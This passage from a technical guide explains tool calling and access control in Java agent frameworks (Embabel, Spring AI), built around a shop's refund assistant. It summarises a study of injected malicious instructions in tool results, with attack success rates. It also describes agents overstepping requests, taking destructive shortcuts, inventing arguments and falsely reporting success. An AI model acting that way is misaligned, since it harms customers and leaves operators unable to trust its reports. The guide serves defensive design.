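        mapOf(ToolCallContext.LOOP_ID_KEY to UUID.randomUUID().toString())
    )
    .withTool(refundOnce)
    .createObject(prompt, SupportReply::class.java)
```

The wrapper recognises a loop by an identifier in the tool call context, the data that Embabel passes to tools without showing it to the model. The application must supply a new identifier for each turn. If the developer leaves it out, the wrapper treats every call as the first and passes it on without an error. A test for this tool should therefore call it twice through the real action and check that only one refund reaches `OrderService`.

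Embabel designed the wrapper for tools that load instructions or other content, where a repeated call only wastes time and tokens. The wrapper is less suitable for payments because it would block a legitimate second refund in the same loop, such as one for another damaged item in the order. It also allows the tool to run again when the customer's next message starts a new loop, so the refund code still needs its own check for duplicates.

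### Loops that do not end

A model can keep requesting tools without ever writing an answer. It might call `lookUpOrder` repeatedly because the delivery status says "pending" and it is waiting for a change. Embabel limits the number of rounds. The documented default is 20 iterations for an agentic tool, which is a tool that prompts a model of its own and gives it further tools. Embabel's *maxToolIterations* gives the same default for an ordinary model interaction in version 0.4.0. The developer can change the limit with `withMaxIterations` on an agentic tool, or for the whole application with this setting from version 0.3.5-SNAPSHOT:

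```yaml
embabel:
  agent:
    platform:
      toolloop:
        max-iterations: 6
```

The refund for order 4417 needs two rounds of tool calls and a final answer, so a limit of six leaves room for a few corrections. Embabel's API page for version 0.4.0 lists `MaxIterationsExceededException` as the exception for exceeding the limit. Code that calls the prompt runner should catch it and send the customer a reply that doesn't depend on the model.

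The limit applies to rounds, and a model can request several tools in one round, so 20 rounds can include far more than 20 refunds. Agentic tools multiply the number further. If an outer loop calls an agentic tool once in each of its 20 rounds, and the inner loop uses all 20 of its own each time, the application sends 420 requests to models. The outer model receives only the inner model's final response as the tool's result. If the inner model issues a refund and leaves it out of that response, the outer model has no sign that the refund took place.

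### Ending the loop early

If a developer sets `returnDirect = true` in `@LlmTool`, the application returns the tool's result to its caller without sending it to the model, so the loop ends before the model writes its answer.

This can be useful for `issueRefund`. The customer would receive the sentence the shop's code wrote, with the correct amount, so the model couldn't misstate it. But the model also couldn't answer the rest of the customer's message or correct a mistake in the call, and any internal detail in the result would go straight to the customer. The setting takes effect only after the method has run, so it doesn't prevent an unwanted refund.

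In Spring AI, `returnDirect` may also fail to keep a result from the model. According to Spring's *ChatModel Tool Calling*, which documents a development version later than 2.0.0, the flag takes effect only if every tool the model called in that round has it. If the model requests `lookUpOrder` and `issueRefund` together and only `issueRefund` has the flag, both results go back to the model. Developers therefore cannot rely on `returnDirect` to hide data from the model provider.

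A tool can also end the loop by throwing one of Embabel's control-flow signals. Embabel turns ordinary exceptions into error results but lets these exceptions through. Embabel's *ReplanRequestedException* (API page, version 0.5.0) describes one of them. A tool that throws it can add objects to the blackboard, and the planner then chooses the next action.

The shop could use this instead of the `RefundProposal` object. The shop would give its model a `reportDamage` tool that puts a `DamageClaim` on the blackboard and requests a new plan. The planner could then select the action that checks the claim and pays the refund.

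Java code commonly catches every `Exception` to hide internal messages. A tool method that does this also catches `ReplanRequestedException`, because it is a `RuntimeException`. The method then returns its fixed error text, and the loop continues without replanning. To prevent this, the method should rethrow anything that implements Embabel's *Tool Control Flow Signal* interface before it handles other exceptions.

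Embabel can also add the signal to an existing tool by wrapping it. In version 0.3.5, the wrapper defined in *ReplanningTool* runs the tool, puts the result on the blackboard and then throws the exception. If a developer wraps `issueRefund` this way, the refund has already happened when the new plan begins, so the actions in that plan need to check the blackboard or the database for the refund before they pay another.

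### Who runs the loop in Spring AI

In Spring AI 1.x, each class that connected to a model provider ran its own private tool loop. Application code sent a prompt and received the final answer, but could not observe or change the steps in between (Tzolov, 2026, *Tool Calling in Spring AI 2.0*). Version 2.0 moved the loop into `ToolCallingAdvisor`. An advisor is a component that processes requests to the model and responses from it, and `ChatClient` runs each request through a chain of advisors. The chain must contain exactly one tool advisor, so a custom one replaces the default (Spring, *ToolCallingAdvisor*).

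Other advisors placed outside the loop have access to the customer's message and the final answer, while those inside run in every round and have access to the tool calls and results. A developer can also extend `ToolCallingAdvisor` to add code before or after each round. This is a convenient place to count iterations, since the loop Tzolov describes continues until the model responds without calling a tool, however many rounds that takes.

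The memory advisor's default position can lead to duplicate refunds. This advisor saves the conversation for the model to use when the customer writes again. By default it sits outside the loop and saves only the customer's message and the model's final reply. Suppose the assistant refunds 24.90 euros but replies only "Sorry about the lid!" When the customer writes the next day to ask about the money, the saved conversation has no record of the refund, and the model may issue another.

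Moving the memory advisor inside the loop saves the tool calls and results as well. In version 2.0, the only built-in stores that can hold them are the in-memory, Redis and Neo4j ones. An oversized result from `lookUpOrder` then stays in storage and goes to the model again in later conversations. The shop could instead leave the advisor where it is and have `lookUpOrder` include past refunds in its summary, which gives the model current information from the database.

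Code that calls the lower-level `ChatModel` interface needs more attention after an upgrade. In 1.x, `ChatModel` ran the requested tools. In 2.0 it returns the tool calls and runs nothing, so an old application may show an empty reply and never make the refund. Its developers can switch to `ChatClient` or write the loop themselves:

```java
ChatResponse response = chatModel.call(prompt);
int rounds = 0;
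while (response.hasToolCalls()) {
    if (++rounds > 6) {
        throw new IllegalStateException("Too many tool rounds");
    }
    ToolExecutionResult outcome = toolManager.executeToolCalls(prompt, response);
    prompt = new Prompt(outcome.conversationHistory(), options);
    response = chatModel.call(prompt);
}
```

`executeToolCalls` finds the tools, runs them and returns the conversation with the calls and results added. Spring's example has the same structure as the code above but no counter, so a developer who copies it has to add one. The code above leaves out the check for `returnDirect`, which a loop with tools that use `returnDirect` would need before the next request. Developers who wanted their own loop used to set `internalToolExecutionEnabled(false)`. Version 2.0 removed this option, and with `ChatClient` they now have to turn off the automatic advisor instead.

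### Side effects that remain after a failure

The refund happens between the second and third requests. If the third request fails because the model provider is unavailable, the action throws an exception and the website may show the customer an error page, but the customer still gets the money. If the customer then submits the form again, a new loop starts, and the model has no record of the first refund.

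Other failures can have the same result. The loop may reach its iteration limit after the refund, or the model may call too many tools that don't exist or return a blank response. Embabel's *toolLoopFactory* names `ExitOnEmptyPolicy` as the default for blank responses in version 0.4.0, which suggests that the loop ends. The final answer may also fail to convert into a `SupportReply`. Embabel's online configuration reference lists a limit of ten attempts at this conversion, 30 milliseconds apart. Developers should test whether a new attempt repeats the tool calls in their release, for example with a harmless tool that counts how often it runs.

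Several calls in one response can leave the work half done. If the shop also had a `sendEmail` tool, the model might request a refund and a confirmation email together. The refund could fail while the email went out, leaving the customer with written confirmation of a payment that never happened. A single tool that pays the refund and then sends the email would keep the steps in order.

Database transactions solve only part of the problem. If `issueRefund` runs in its own Spring transaction, the database normally saves the changes when the method returns, before the model has written its answer. A transaction around the whole action could undo those changes after a later failure, but it would hold a database connection while the application waited for the model. It also couldn't undo an email or a payment, since those happen outside the database.

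The shop's code has to handle those effects itself. Before it contacts the payment provider, `issueRefund` can save a record that a refund for order 4417 has started, then add the outcome afterwards. The record needs its own transaction so that a later failure doesn't erase it. If the action then fails, the application can look up the record and tell the customer that the refund went through, or ask staff to check with the provider. The shop can also postpone the payment until the model has finished, as with the `RefundProposal` object, so that a failure in the tool loop happens before any money moves.

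## Limiting which tools the model can reach

The shop's assistant needs to look up an order to answer "where is my parcel?", but it doesn't need to refund it. Leaving `issueRefund` out of that prompt follows the security rule of least privilege, under which a component should have only the authority its current task needs.

Because Embabel developers add tools for each model call, two actions of one agent can give the same model different powers:

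```java
@Action
public ParcelReply answerParcelQuestion(ParcelQuestion question, OperationContext context) {
    return context.ai().withDefaultLlm()
        .withToolObject(orderQueries)          // can only read orders
        .createObject("Answer: " + question.text(), ParcelReply.class);
}

@Action
public SupportReply handleDamage(DamageReport report, OperationContext context) {
    return context.ai().withDefaultLlm()
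        .withToolObject(orderQueries)
        .withTool(refundFor(report.order()))   // can refund this one order
        .createObject("Help with: " + report.text(), SupportReply.class);
}
```

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats every tool a model can see as authority the model holds while it can see that tool. In the paper's example, an email assistant summarising a message doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete email. If it has them while reading a stranger's message, the operator depends on the model to ignore any instructions in that message. A guardrail could still reject a call after the model requests it, but removing the tools prevents the call from being made at all.

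The step that selects which action runs also determines which tools the model gets. If a model sorts the shop's incoming messages, a customer who calls a late parcel "damaged" may have their message sent to the action with the refund tool. LangChain4j's `ToolProvider` can have the same weakness. Johnson and colleagues describe the application using it to choose tools based on the user's message, for example adding booking tools when the text contains "booking". This keeps irrelevant tools out of most prompts, but the customer can influence the choice, so the refund code still has to check every payment.

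NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* gives a starting point for deciding which tools to include. It recommends letting agents search and read databases, ticketing systems and similar records, and draft updates to them, with someone reviewing each change before it takes effect. Agents may also draft emails but need a review before sending them. By that standard, the shop's assistant could look up orders and draft refunds in most conversations, but only a few actions would have a tool that pays them.

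### Separate classes, filters and tool groups

The simplest way to keep reading and paying apart is to put them in different classes:

```java
public class OrderQueries {

    private final OrderReader orders;   // this interface has no refund method

    public OrderQueries(OrderReader orders) {
        this.orders = orders;
    }

    @LlmTool(description = "Find an order. Returns items, price and delivery status.")
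    public OrderSummary lookUpOrder(String orderNumber) {
        return orders.summary(orderNumber);
    }
}
```

`issueRefund` moves to a second class, `RefundTools`. The split also limits what a badly written tool can do, because `OrderQueries` receives an `OrderReader` and has no payment code to call. If the shop connects `OrderReader` to the database through a read-only account, even a tool that runs the wrong query cannot change an order.

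Some classes are hard to split, such as a domain object with both kinds of method. A method filter can limit which of the object's methods the model can call in a single prompt, but every action that uses the object has to apply the filter.

Tool groups are the usual place to limit tools from MCP servers. Suppose the parcel carrier's server offers `trackParcel` and also `redirectParcel`, which sends a parcel to a new address. The shop can name the tool it wants in its configuration, in the format that Embabel documents:

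```yaml
embabel:
  agent:
    platform:
      tools:
        includes:
          parcels:
            description: Track parcels
            provider: Carrier
            tools:
              - trackParcel
```

An action then calls `withToolGroup("parcels")` and gets tracking without redirection. If the carrier adds a `cancelDelivery` tool next month, this group leaves it out.

Developers can also define a group in Java or Kotlin with a filter function. The web group in Embabel's example accepts tools whose names contain "brave" or "fetch", except one excluded because of rate limits. Matching part of a name is risky when someone else maintains the server. If they added a tool called `fetch_and_publish`, it would pass this filter, so comparing complete names is safer.

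The tools in a group can also differ between environments. The "web" role might provide one search tool on a developer's laptop and a search tool plus a browser in production. A reviewer who reads only the action can't tell which tools it gives the model, and tests need to load the production configuration to check them.

### Whether declared permissions block anything

Every tool group also has a set of permissions. The web group in the example declares `ToolGroupPermission.INTERNET_ACCESS`, so a reader might assume that a group without this permission can't use the internet.

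Embabel's tools chapter lists a tool group's permissions with its name, provider and description, as metadata that declares what access the group requires. Embabel's *permissions*, an API page for version 0.2.0, instead defines them as what the group's tools "are allowed to do". Neither description mentions a check that stops a tool from doing more than its group declares. The code may still contain one, but developers should assume that the permissions are only descriptive until a test shows otherwise. They can test this by creating a group with an empty permission set, giving it a tool that requests a page from a server they control, and seeing whether the request arrives.

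With an MCP tool, Embabel could at most refuse to offer or call it. The carrier's server runs on the carrier's machines, so nothing in the shop's JVM can restrict its network connections.

The label is still useful for finding every group declared to need the internet. To block connections from its own process, the shop needs network rules outside the application, such as firewall rules. NVIDIA recommends allowing connections only to listed destinations.

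In NetSuite, Oracle's business software, a custom tool is visible only to users who have all the permissions declared in its definition, according to Oracle's *permission*. Even for those users, their role limits which data the tool can read and which operations it can perform.

### Tools that unlock during the loop

The limits above stay fixed for the whole model interaction. Embabel also has two agentic tools that change which tools their inner model can use as it works.

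`PlaybookTool` keeps an inner tool locked until a condition holds. The condition can be that the model has called another tool, that a tool has returned an object of a given type, or that such an object is on the blackboard. Developers can also write their own conditions. If the model calls a locked tool, Embabel returns a message pointing it to the steps it must take first.

How much protection the lock gives depends on its condition. With `.withTool(refundThisOrder).unlockedBy(lookUpOrderTool)`, the model can unlock the refund by looking up an order, and the message includes an instruction to do so. This prevents refunds before a lookup, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the payment. One of Johnson and colleagues' examples unlocks a tool after three iterations, a condition the model meets just by continuing to work.

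A condition that the model can't meet by itself gives more protection:

```java
PlaybookTool refundDesk = new PlaybookTool("refundDesk", "Handle a damaged order")
    .withTools(lookUpOrderTool)
    .withTool(refundThisOrder).unlockedByBlackboard(RefundApproval.class)
    .withParameter(Tool.Parameter.string("complaint", "What the customer reported"));
```

Here the refund stays locked until a `RefundApproval` is on the blackboard. The shop's code should create that object only after a member of staff has approved the payment, and no tool should be able to publish one. The condition checks only the object's type, so an approval for order 4420 would also unlock a refund for order 4417. `refundThisOrder` must therefore compare the order numbers. The lock covers only the copy of the tool inside `refundDesk`. If the action also adds `refundThisOrder` directly to the prompt runner, the outer model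 can call it without an approval.

`StateMachineTool` ties tools to named states. In the manual's example, an order moves through `DRAFT`, `CONFIRMED`, `SHIPPED` and `DELIVERED`. In `DRAFT`, the model can add items or confirm the order. Calling the confirmation tool changes the state to `CONFIRMED`, and only then can the model ship the order. Some tools, such as a status query, are available in every state.

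These states put the calls in order, but the model itself triggers each change of state, so in the example it can confirm an order and then ship it without asking anyone. The tool's state can also differ from the order's state in the database. The example always starts in `DRAFT` and takes the order number from the model, so the model can add items to an order that has already been delivered unless the method checks. The application can load the order itself and set the starting state with `startingIn`. A test should check whether a failed confirmation still moves the tool to `CONFIRMED`.

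For business processes where predictability matters, Johnson and colleagues recommend Embabel's planner or its typed state workflows over a model that orchestrates tools. The shop could follow this advice by using the `RefundProposal` design, in which no model has a refund tool.

### Unfolding tools reduce clutter

A model with a hundred tools has to process a hundred descriptions in every request, and it may choose badly among them. `UnfoldingTool` addresses this by hiding a set of tools behind one. The model might first receive only `database_operations`, described as a tool it can call to see more. When it does, Embabel replaces that tool with the inner ones, such as `query_table`, `insert_record` and `delete_record`, plus a guide that lists them if the model calls `database_operations` again.

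This saves tokens and makes it easier to choose a tool, but it doesn't limit what the model is allowed to do. The model can call `database_operations` without approval and then delete records. Developers can also nest these tools. In Johnson and colleagues' illustration, one administrative tool reveals five categories with twenty tools each, so any of the hundred tools is at most two calls away. An `exclusive` option removes all other tools once the set unfolds, which helps when a model keeps choosing the wrong tool, but the inner tools remain available.

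An unfolding tool can also group its tools into categories. A file tool might have "read" and "write" categories, and the model passes the category it needs. Developers set the category in the `@LlmTool` annotation, and a method without one is included in every category. If someone adds `deleteFile` and forgets to mark it as "write", a model that selects "read" also gets `deleteFile`.

Hidden tools make a review harder. If a class has the `@UnfoldingTools` annotation, `withToolObject` offers its methods as a single tool, so a test that checks only the first request to the model shows one harmless-looking name. Embabel also automatically includes nested classes with the same annotation. To list everything an action can do, a reviewer has to open each of these tools and list its contents.

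The same inventory should include agents that the action offers as tools. Embabel's `Subagent` appears to the calling model as one tool, but it runs a complete agent with its own tools. If the parcel action offers a support agent that can issue refunds, the parcel model can cause a refund by delegating to that agent. `BlackboardTools` lets a model list and retrieve the objects that earlier actions left on the blackboard, including customer records unrelated to the current question.

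### Access levels and connections that the model chooses

One example in the Embabel manual uses an unfolding tool called `api_operations` and stores it in a variable named `permissionBasedTool`. The tool takes an argument called `accessLevel`, which can be "basic", "advanced" or "admin". A function that the developer writes reads the argument and returns the matching tools. To get the administrator's tools, the model sends this:

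```json
{ "name": "api_operations", "arguments": { "accessLevel": "admin" } }
```

The function finds the word "admin" and returns all the tools, Embabel adds them to the loop, and the model can call the admin tool in the next round. The code never checks who is logged in. A customer could ask for something that only staff may do, and the model might reasonably conclude that it needs admin access and request it. In the Java version, the function returns only the basic tool if the level is unknown or the JSON is unreadable, but it grants every well-formed request.

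A privilege that the model selects for itself is not access control. The argument records what the model wants, and an access decision needs facts that the model can't supply, such as the user's role in the login session. The application can use that role before it sends the prompt:

```java
List<Tool> allowed = switch (session.role()) {
    case CUSTOMER -> List.of(lookUpOrderTool);
    case SUPPORT_STAFF -> List.of(lookUpOrderTool, refundThisOrder);
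};

return context.ai().withDefaultLlm()
    .withTools(allowed)
    .createObject(prompt, SupportReply.class);
```

A team that still wants the tools to unfold can implement Embabel's `ProgressiveTool` interface. Its `innerTools` method receives the current agent process, so the code can choose tools based on information the application stored in that process.

Another example in the manual lets the model choose a database. The model passes a `connection` argument such as "prod-db.example.com", and the function creates a query tool and an insert tool for that address. Johnson and colleagues present this as an advantage over searching a list of existing tools, because the argument changes how the new tools behave. They suggest it for systems that serve several customers whose data must stay separate, and for letting the model choose between development and production environments.

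In those cases, letting the model choose the database also lets it choose what data it can access. A model that is supposed to insert test data could pick production, and one that works for one tenant could open another's database. The argument in the example is also free text, so if the function attaches a stored password to whatever address it receives, it would send the password to a wrong or malicious address. Replacing the text with a fixed list of databases would stop unknown addresses, but the model could still pick the wrong database from the list. The application should choose the connection based on the tenant in the login session and create the tools for that database only. It should also choose the cart in the same chapter's shopping cart example, which takes a `cart_id` from the model, because the tools there include a checkout.

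### Tool chaining and the wrong user

In the manual's example of tool chaining, a `User` class has an annotated `updateEmail` method. `withToolChainingFrom(User.class)` lets the model call this method once another tool returns a user. The method takes only the new address, because it acts on the returned user. This works only when the tool returns a single object, so `updateEmail` stays unavailable if a search returns a list of users.

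The manual's prompt asks the model to find Alice and change her address to alice@new.com. Suppose an employee also wants to know whether Bob has a company address. Since the latest object of a type replaces the earlier one, the following can happen:

1. The model fetches Alice, and `updateEmail` now acts on Alice.
2. The model fetches Bob to check his address, and `updateEmail` now acts on Bob.
3. The model calls `updateEmail` with "alice@new.com", and Bob's record receives Alice's address.

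The manual covers only Alice. The case with Bob is inferred from its rule about the latest object, so a team that uses chaining should test it. The model would be unlikely to detect the error, because the example method returns "Email updated to" followed by the address, without a name. If the application sends password resets by email, Alice could take over Bob's account. Parallel tool calls could make the outcome harder to predict, since the latest object may depend on which lookup finishes last.

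One remedy is to make the model name its target and have the method compare it with the connected object:

```java
@LlmTool(description = "Change the email address of the user fetched last.")
public String updateEmail(
        @LlmTool.Param(description = "ID of the user to change") String userId,
        @LlmTool.Param(description = "New email address") String newEmail) {
    if (!id.equals(userId)) {
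        return "Nothing changed. The user fetched last is " + id + ".";
    }
    email = newEmail;
    return "Changed the email address of user " + id + ".";
}
```

The call in step 3 would now contain Alice's ID, and the method would reject it. This catches a mix-up, but it doesn't check whether the employee is allowed to edit either account.

Embabel lets developers restrict chaining with a condition on the returned object. An example in the manual exposes the tools only if the user's role is "admin". It is easy to misread because the condition checks the role of the user the model has fetched, not the person making the request. In a conversation with an ordinary customer, the model could therefore edit administrators' accounts but no others. The condition also receives the agent process, so developers can use it to compare the fetched user with the logged-in one instead.

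`withToolChainingFromAny` is broader still because it makes the annotated methods of any returned object callable, whatever its class. It also drops those of the previous object. A developer who adds a lookup tool to such a prompt may also be adding every annotated method of the object it returns.

Chained tools also bypass the locks described earlier. In `PlaybookTool` they are available whether or not the unlock conditions are met, and in `StateMachineTool` they are available in every state. Suppose the shop adds `withToolChainingFrom(Order.class)` to `refundDesk` so that the model can look up an order's delivery date. If `Order` also has an annotated `refund` method, the model can call it as soon as a lookup returns the order, even if `refundThisOrder` is still locked because there is no `RefundApproval`. Classes used for chaining should expose only read methods as tools, or each write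 method needs its own check.

### Gating tools by risk and authorisation

Iyer and Babu tested a stricter form of conditional access, which they call risk-aware causal gating. Before every step, their software recalculates which tools the model may see. Each tool needs a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk and the authorisation it needs. Tools that only read are low risk, tools that make reversible changes are medium risk, and tools that send, delete, share or pay are high risk. When two people labelled a tool differently, Iyer and Babu used the higher risk label.

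For the request "Reply to Dana's budget email and send it", the software plans to search for the email, read it, create a draft and send it. It then shows the model only the tools for the next step. It hides `send_email` until the fact `recipient_confirmed` is present. If the next tool in the plan lacks its authorisation, the software offers a tool that can establish it, such as a confirmation step. If no trusted tool can do so, the software withholds the risky action and requests outside help.

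The planner chooses between routes with a score. In the experiments every step cost 1, so the score was:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the planner avoids risk. For example, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 4λ, and a detour of three low-risk steps scores 3. When λ is 0.25, the high-risk step scores 2, so the planner chooses it. When λ is 1, that step scores 5, so the planner takes the detour.

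The test set, RiskGate, has 182 tasks with simulated email, calendar and file tools. In 80 of them, a dangerous tool looks useful before it has authorisation or when the task doesn't need it at all. For the attack trials, Iyer and Babu put malicious instructions into the simulated results of those 80 tasks, in three wordings each. A scripted agent obeyed the instructions whenever it could see the target tool. They compared several ways of choosing the visible tools from a collection of about 100:

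| Tools the agent could see | Tasks completed | Unauthorised risky tools shown per task | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tools | 100% | 76.16 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 5.51 | 100% |
| All tools whose required facts were present | 100% | 3.11 | 75% |
| Next tools on the shortest route | 100% | 0.11 | 25% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0 | 0% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

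Keyword matching removed most of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks because it selects tools for relevance and a dangerous tool can be relevant.

The gate blocked every attack at all tested values of λ, but the planner completed fewer tasks at the lower values. In tasks that offered a risky shortcut, a planner with a low λ chose a short route through a dangerous tool, the gate withheld that tool, and the task failed. From λ = 1 upwards, the planner took the longer, authorised route and completed these tasks. This required a few extra steps. With real models, gating used an average of 2,456 tokens per task, compared with 2,101 for the shortest route without a gate.

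The seven real models, all hosted, included Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each made the dangerous call in 25% of trials without the gate and in none with it. These identical figures are weak evidence of how well the models resist malicious instructions, because the test software forced them to pick a tool where the provider allowed it. The ungated method also shows only the next tools on the route, so a model may have had no safe alternative.

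The zero in the gated rows also follows largely from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the software hides. The study adds evidence that hiding tools doesn't have to prevent legitimate work, but Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves. They say the most important gap is that they haven't tested the approach on an independent benchmark.

The protection also depends on what can establish an authorisation. When attacks could forge the required fact, their success rate rose from zero to 25%, the same as without the gate. In RiskGate, `read_email` establishes both `recipient_confirmed` and `deletion_approved`. Iyer and Babu treat the tool as trusted because, in their design, the approval comes from verified metadata or an explicit user action and never from the email's text. A developer who copies the idea could easily miss that distinction and build a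 system where opening an email counts as permission to delete it. For the shop, the equivalent mistake would be letting `lookUpOrder` unlock the refund.

The gate doesn't check the tool's arguments either. Once a member of staff has approved a refund for the cracked lid, the model can see the refund tool and could request 249 euros instead of 24.90.

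## Wrong and unrequested actions without an attacker

A model can request a refund of 249 euros instead of 24.90 even when nobody is trying to deceive it. It may lose a decimal point, or confuse the price of one item with the price of the whole order. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classifies threats to agents by their source and separates flaws in the agent itself from attacks by outsiders. These flaws include misread input, lost context, faulty reasoning and poor decisions.

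In a chatbot without tools, the same flaws produce only wrong text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that access to files, email or databases can turn failures in text generation into side effects.

### From the wrong tool to a false report

A customer might ask, "Would I get my money back if the lid arrived cracked?" The customer wants to know the returns policy, so a model that responds by calling `issueRefund` has picked the wrong tool. A framework can reject a call to a nonexistent tool, but `issueRefund` exists, so the refund goes ahead.

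The model can also pick the right tool and give it the wrong arguments. It might swap two digits in an order number and refund order 4471 by mistake, or refund both items in an order when only one broke. The input schema accepts both calls because the types are correct. With tool chaining, even correct arguments can change the wrong record.

Sometimes the model lacks a fact it needs and makes one up. `issueRefund` requires an order number. If the customer hasn't given one, the model should ask, but it may fill in a plausible number instead. The `OrderTools` class makes this more likely, because its parameter description gives 4417 as an example and a real order has that number. Describing the format instead, such as "four digits, printed on the invoice", would give the model no number to copy. The shop could also add a tool without arguments that lists the logged-in customer's orders.

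Some tasks in CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, test for invented facts by leaving out a tool, parameter or result that the assistant needs. The assistant has to say so instead of making something up (*TRACE*, 2026). According to *Policy as Code* (2026), the benchmark has 58 tools, 19 policies and 254 public tasks, and its main score counts a task only if the assistant passes it in all three trials.

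A call can also contain no errors and still do more than the user asked. The customer wants a refund for the lid, and the model pays it but also cancels their next order because it assumes they have lost confidence in the shop. *OverAct* (2026) treats such behaviour as over-helpfulness in the choice of tools rather than in the text. It studies tool calls that access private user data, which can be overreach even when they change nothing.

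*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies overreach by whether the agent crosses a data, tool, scope or time boundary. The shop's assistant would cross the data boundary if it read a customer's old complaints to answer a question about one parcel, and the tool boundary if it used a refund tool when the shop had allowed only lookups. Cancelling the next order would exceed the scope of the request. The assistant would cross the time boundary if it kept checking the parcel after the conversation ended and later issued a refund.

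A model may also take a destructive shortcut to finish a task. Suppose a customer wants to change the delivery address of an order, and the shop has tools for cancelling and placing orders but none for editing them. The model could cancel the order and place it again with the new address, but the customer may lose a discount, or someone else may buy the last teapot in stock before the new order is placed. In this case, adding a `changeAddress` tool would make the assistant safer by removing the reason for the shortcut.

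Finally, the model may report a success that never happened, even if the tool returned an accurate error or the model never called the tool. The customer then stops asking for money that the shop hasn't sent. The application can catch the false report by comparing the reply with its own refund records.

### Excessive agency

Developers can't prevent every mistake a model makes, but they can limit the damage, which is the subject of OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. *Excessive Agency* defines its subject as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The definition therefore covers damage from an order number the model invented as well as damage from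 a criminal's instruction.

OWASP names three root causes. One is excessive functionality, which means that the model can call functions its job doesn't require. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents but chooses an extension that can also modify and delete them. The shop would make this mistake by giving its parcel assistant `issueRefund`.

A tool has excessive permissions if it has more access to the systems behind it than it needs, for example if `lookUpOrder` only reads orders but uses a database account that can also delete them. OWASP also warns against tools that act for one user through an account with access to everyone's files.

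Excessive autonomy means the application carries out high-impact actions without independent verification or approval. The one-line `issueRefund` checks nothing, so it has this problem even if the model has no other tools and the payment account can only issue refunds.

The remedies address different mistakes. Removing tools and narrowing permissions won't stop the damage assistant from refunding 249 instead of 24.90, because it needs to be able to issue refunds. Preventing that mistake requires a check on the amount or a person's approval. Even if the developer has fixed all three causes, the model can still falsely report success, because it can do so without calling a tool. OWASP also recommends logging and limiting the number of calls, but says these measures only reduce the harm.

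Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, which gives the same three causes as before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement as well as recorded incidents. Prompt injection came first although it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, so the higher ranking of excessive agency doesn't prove that it now causes damage more often.

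### What the list for agentic applications adds

In December 2025, OWASP also released a separate list for agents, introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Its second entry, ASI02, is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the causes as ambiguous prompts, excess privilege and poisoned inputs, of which only the last requires an attacker.

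According to the security vendor Fidelis Security, OWASP presents tool misuse as an evolution of excessive agency for AI agents. The new entry focuses more on how an agent uses tools it is allowed to have. In *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, Velida goes through the entry's eight recommendations while securing a personal health assistant with twelve read-only tools. They include a maximum call rate for each tool, budgets that cut off access when the agent exceeds them, and monitoring for suspicious sequences, such as a database read followed by an external transfer. For the shop, a budget could stop an assistant from issuing fifty small refunds in an hour, even if each one looks reasonable.

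Velida's tools show that a limit can itself introduce an error. One tool rejects date ranges longer than 365 days and returns a message explaining the limit. Another silently caps the page size at 50 records, so a model that requested 200 could present the 50 it received as the complete set. A tool that caps its results should include the cap in what it returns.

### How often models complete the task

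*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* presents the leaderboard as a test of how well models call tools in a wide range of real-world settings. In version 4, agentic tasks involving web search and memory make up 40% of the score, and conversations of several turns make up 30%. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *BFCL* listed scores from 7.2 to 77.5 for 56 model variants. It omits who evaluated the top entry and with what software, so these scores are only a rough guide.

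Another benchmark, tau-bench, tests agents in conversations with simulated users, for example about changing a flight. In December 2025, the maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results because its demonstration file contained tasks from the test. They have also paused updates.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a harder test of the same general type. It has 507 business tasks, 98 of them in retail, where the agent has 16 tools that write data and 17 that only read it. In a typical retail task, a simulated customer wants to change or refund part of an order. The agent has to find the right item, check whether it is eligible, obtain any missing confirmation and update only that record. Code then checks the final database state and fails the attempt if a change is wrong, missing or unnecessary.

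The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on each task. These are the results for three of them:

| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 had the best single-attempt score of all the models. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but it solved only about one in nine on all 20. A developer who keeps trying the shop's assistant until a refund works learns that it can succeed, but learns little about how reliably it will work for the next twenty customers.

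Many failed attempts also ended normally after valid tool calls that changed data. An application that checks only for exceptions and malformed JSON would have counted these attempts as successes.

Other benchmarks show similar gaps. In *CRAB-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 solved more tasks at least once in four attempts than any other model, but it solved only 12% of tasks all four times. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tests models with unreliable tools, as the shop's would be if the carrier's server failed or returned bad data. On its scale, GPT-5.4 scored 0.453 overall and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.410.

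### Why small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets 98% of its tool calls right and each call is independent of the others. The chance that it gets 20 calls in a row right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about a third of 20-call tasks would contain at least one wrong call. To get all 20 right in 90% of tasks, the model would need to get about 99.5% of its calls right.

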